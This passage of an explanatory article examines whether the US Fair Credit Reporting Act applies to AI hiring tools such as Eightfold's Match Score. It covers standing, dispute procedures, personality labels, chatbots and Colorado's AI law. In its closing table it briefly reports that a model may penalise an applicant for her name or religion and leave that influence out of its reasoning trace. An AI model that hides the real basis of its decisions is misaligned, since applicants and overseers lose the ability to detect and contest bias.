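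The Act covers companies that, for a fee, regularly assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to others. If Eightfold's software only sorts records that an employer already holds, it is hard to see why the Act should apply. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* compares this to selling database software, which does not make a firm a reporting agency when customers store personal data in it. But if Eightfold adds data from LinkedIn, or keeps one employer's applicant data and uses it to score people for another, as the complaint alleges, it looks much more like a background-check company.

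Eightfold may have other defenses. *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* suggests that the court might consider an exemption for information solely about "transactions or experiences" between a person and the company making the report. This exemption seems a poor fit for a profile that draws on outside websites. The plaintiffs rely on 2024 guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which indicated that algorithmic hiring scores could fall under the Act, but the Trump administration rescinded that guidance in May 2025, according to FindLaw.

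The move to federal court could matter because federal judges can hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court allowed damages for the false match only for the 1,853 people whose reports had been sent to a business. Kistler and Bhaumik may therefore need evidence that an employer received their scores.

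If the women can't satisfy a federal judge, the case would probably return to state court. *California Courts of Appeal Split on Standing Requirement* (Fliegel and Simons, 2026) reports that California's First District Court of Appeal decided in June that claims under the Act don't require a concrete injury in state court. Other California appeal courts disagree, but the First District covers the county where the women sued.

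### How a dispute works under the Act

Suppose a background-check company tells an employer that the job applicant has a fraud conviction, which really belongs to a woman with the same name. The Act then works roughly as follows:

1. **Coverage.** The report counts as a "consumer report" if it comes from a reporting agency, bears on her character, reputation, personal characteristics or similar matters, and someone uses it or expects to use it in deciding about credit, insurance or a job.
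2. **Consent.** Before ordering it, the employer must tell her in a separate document and get her written permission.
3. **Notice.** Before rejecting her because of the report, the employer must give her a copy and a description of her rights.
4. **Access.** She can ask the agency for her file and the sources of the information in it.
5. **Dispute.** She tells the agency which item is wrong. It has 30 days to investigate, or up to 45 if she sends more information during that time.
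6. **Deletion.** The agency must correct or delete any item that is inaccurate or that it cannot verify.
7. **Notice to recipients.** If she asks, the agency must tell employers who received the report in the past two years that it has deleted the item.

The third step deals with the applicant's basic problem, which is that she did not see the claim. The employer knows what the report says and how to reach her, so the Act makes the employer responsible for telling her.

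At the sixth step, she doesn't have to prove that the conviction isn't hers. The agency must confirm that it is, and a birth date in the court record may be enough to show otherwise. Nobody needs to know how the agency's software matched the two names, because the dispute is only about whether the item is accurate. To help the correction last, the Act also bars the agency from restoring a deleted item unless the item's source certifies that it is accurate and complete. If the agency does restore the item, it must notify her.

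The procedure has weaknesses. The Act doesn't specify how long the employer must wait after giving her the report (five business days is common), or require it to keep the job open while the agency investigates. A cautiously worded report can also be hard to challenge. In *Erickson v. First Advantage* (2020), a man volunteered with his son's Little League team, and his background check listed a sex offender with the same name, with a notice that the record might not be his. A federal appeals court held that the report was accurate because such a record existed. A court could apply the same reasoning to a machine-written answer that the applicant "may be" the woman convicted of fraud.

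### How often credit-report disputes succeed

In a study that the Federal Trade Commission sent to Congress in December 2012, 1,001 people checked their reports from the three main credit bureaus. About one in four found an error that might affect their credit score. About four in five of those who filed disputes got some change to a report. Just over one in ten of all participants ended up with a different score, and about one in twenty had a change of more than 25 points.

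An 80 per cent success rate is impressive for a process that needs no lawyer and no explanation of the scoring formula, but it probably overstates what people achieve alone, because the researchers helped participants go through their reports. Some of the changes were partial, and a deletion doesn't prove that an item was false, because a bureau may delete it when a lender doesn't reply. In a 2015 follow-up study, the Commission contacted 121 participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved in their favour. About 70 per cent still believed that some of the information was wrong.

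People also still sue in large numbers. Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High* reports that a rise in credit-reporting disputes helped push federal consumer protection cases to a ten-year high in 2025. Some of the rise may be due to the damages people can win rather than a worse dispute process.

Checking the items in a file can't reveal every kind of error. Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026) describes a suit over a coding error that allegedly changed some of the scores a credit reporting agency sent to third parties during three weeks in 2022. A borrower could have found every loan in her file correct while lenders received the wrong score. Someone would have had to recalculate the score to find the error, as the Houston teachers wanted to do with theirs.

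### Is she an introvert?

These studies concern debts and payments, which a lender can look up. An Eightfold profile, if the complaint is right, contains more varied kinds of claims. An applicant can disprove a wrong job title with a contract, and a test would probably let her disprove an inference that she lacks a skill. The label "introvert" is harder to disprove, because people differ by degree and no record shows where introversion begins.

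It is unclear what Eightfold would have to do to "verify" that label. If it had to confirm that she is an introvert, it usually couldn't, and would have to delete the label whenever someone objected. If it only had to confirm that its model had inferred the label from her profile, every dispute would fail. Courts might also avoid choosing between these readings. Some federal appeals courts ask whether disputed information is objectively and readily verifiable, and many personality labels would fail that test, which could leave an applicant with no remedy.

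ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) notes that the Act has long covered reports containing opinions, interviews and information about reputation. So the employer would still have to show her the label, even if she couldn't get it removed.

Claims stated as probabilities are even harder to dispute. Suppose 70 out of 100 people with a similar work history are introverts by some agreed test, and the applicant is one of the other 30. Labelling her an "introvert" would be false, but a report that gives her a "70 per cent chance of being an introvert" could still be accurate about people with her history, and her own test result wouldn't prove it wrong.

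Her better objection might be that introversion has little to do with the job. Brookings' *Digital footprints and job matching* describes "cultural fit" as vague, subjective and often a way for bias to enter hiring, and says the links between candidates' traits and success at work remain unclear. The Act's dispute procedure doesn't help here because it concerns accuracy and completeness, and a label can be accurate but irrelevant.

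The Match Score is the hardest part to dispute. If the employer rejects the applicant, nobody will find out whether she would have done the job well. According to Outten & Golden and Towards Justice, Eightfold says in its marketing that its training data records which candidates got interviews, offers or jobs. A model that learns from such data partly predicts what employers will do. A low score could then be "correct" because employers have tended to reject people like her, whether or not they were right to.

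She might not even get the score by asking Eightfold for her file, because the Act exempts "risk scores or predictors" from an agency's duty to disclose a file. The employer's copy of the report should still include the score if the court accepts that it is part of the report. The right to an explanation that CK won in Europe would be more useful for finding out what had lowered the score.

### If the employer just asks a chatbot

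The Act would probably not cover an employer who types an applicant's name into a general chatbot, even though the answer might well bear on her character and the employer might use it to reject her. The chatbot's maker could argue that it does not assemble information in order to supply reports on job applicants, and that most of its users ask about other things.

In earlier cases, whether the Act applied depended on the purpose of the information. Inside Class Actions' *Court Grants in Part Dismissal of Certain Privacy Claims* (2022) describes a suit over a risk score that retailers used on their customers. The court held that the score was not a consumer report because it did not bear on anyone's eligibility for credit, even though the company behind it called itself a consumer reporting agency. The Federal Trade Commission likewise says, in guidance that the Eightfold complaint cites,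 that a company selling background checks can't escape the Act by saying it isn't a consumer reporting agency. An AI company that sold a tool to search the web for applicants' names and write reports for recruiters would be in a much weaker legal position than one that offered a general chatbot.

Applying the Act to general chatbots would also be awkward, because the company behind a chatbot may have no file on the applicant from which to delete an entry. The employer's duties would be easier to apply. A law could require employers to show an applicant an AI system's answer about her before rejecting her because of it. Courts would not have to decide whether the chatbot company is a reporting agency. The employer would need to save the text and wait a few days before rejecting her.

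### Colorado's shorter list of duties

An AI law that Colorado passed in 2024 would have covered important decisions, including hiring, in which AI was a substantial factor, whether or not the software company was a reporting agency. After an adverse decision, the organisation using the system would have had to tell the person the main reasons for it, how the system had contributed, and the kinds and sources of data the system had used. The person could then have corrected wrong data and appealed, with human review where technically feasible.

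That appeal might have suited someone a system had labelled an introvert, since she could have argued to a human reviewer that the label was irrelevant. But she would have had to rely on the employer's account of its reasons, and only the state's attorney general could have enforced the law, whereas the federal Act lets people sue for themselves.

Colorado has since repealed the 2024 law. Its replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes narrower notice and disclosure duties, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*. Colorado applicants therefore can't rely on the explanation and appeal that the earlier law provided for.

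### The file or the reasoning trace

A right to see reasoning traces might give Kistler nothing. According to the complaint, a language model turns text into numbers and a second model combines them into the Match Score. Neither step requires a written chain of thought. The table compares what an applicant could learn from each record if the hiring system used a reasoning model, which would produce a trace.

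| What went wrong | What the file would show | What the trace might show |
|---|---|---|
| The system mixed her up with a namesake | The other woman's record, and where it came from | How the model matched the two, if it wrote this down |
| Her most recent job is missing | The gap | Perhaps a remark that she seems to be out of work |
| The system labelled her an introvert | The label, if the system stored it | Perhaps the evidence the model used |
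| The model marked her down for her name or religion | Nothing unusual | Often nothing, because models tend to omit such influences |
| A coding error changed the final score | Nothing unusual, unless she can recalculate the score | Probably nothing |

The file is clearly better than the trace for the first two errors. The applicant can compare it with what she knows about her own life, and the agency can check her objection without understanding the model. The file is also safer to hand over, since a trace may contain the employer's private notes or details of other candidates. Neither record helps much with the last two errors, which someone would have to find by changing the inputs or rerunning the calculation.

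The trace is most useful for contesting inferences. Suppose the file correctly records a two-year gap in her employment, which she spent caring for a parent, and the trace shows that the model inferred she had struggled to find work. She couldn't have disputed the gap itself, but now she can ask the agency to add the reason for it.
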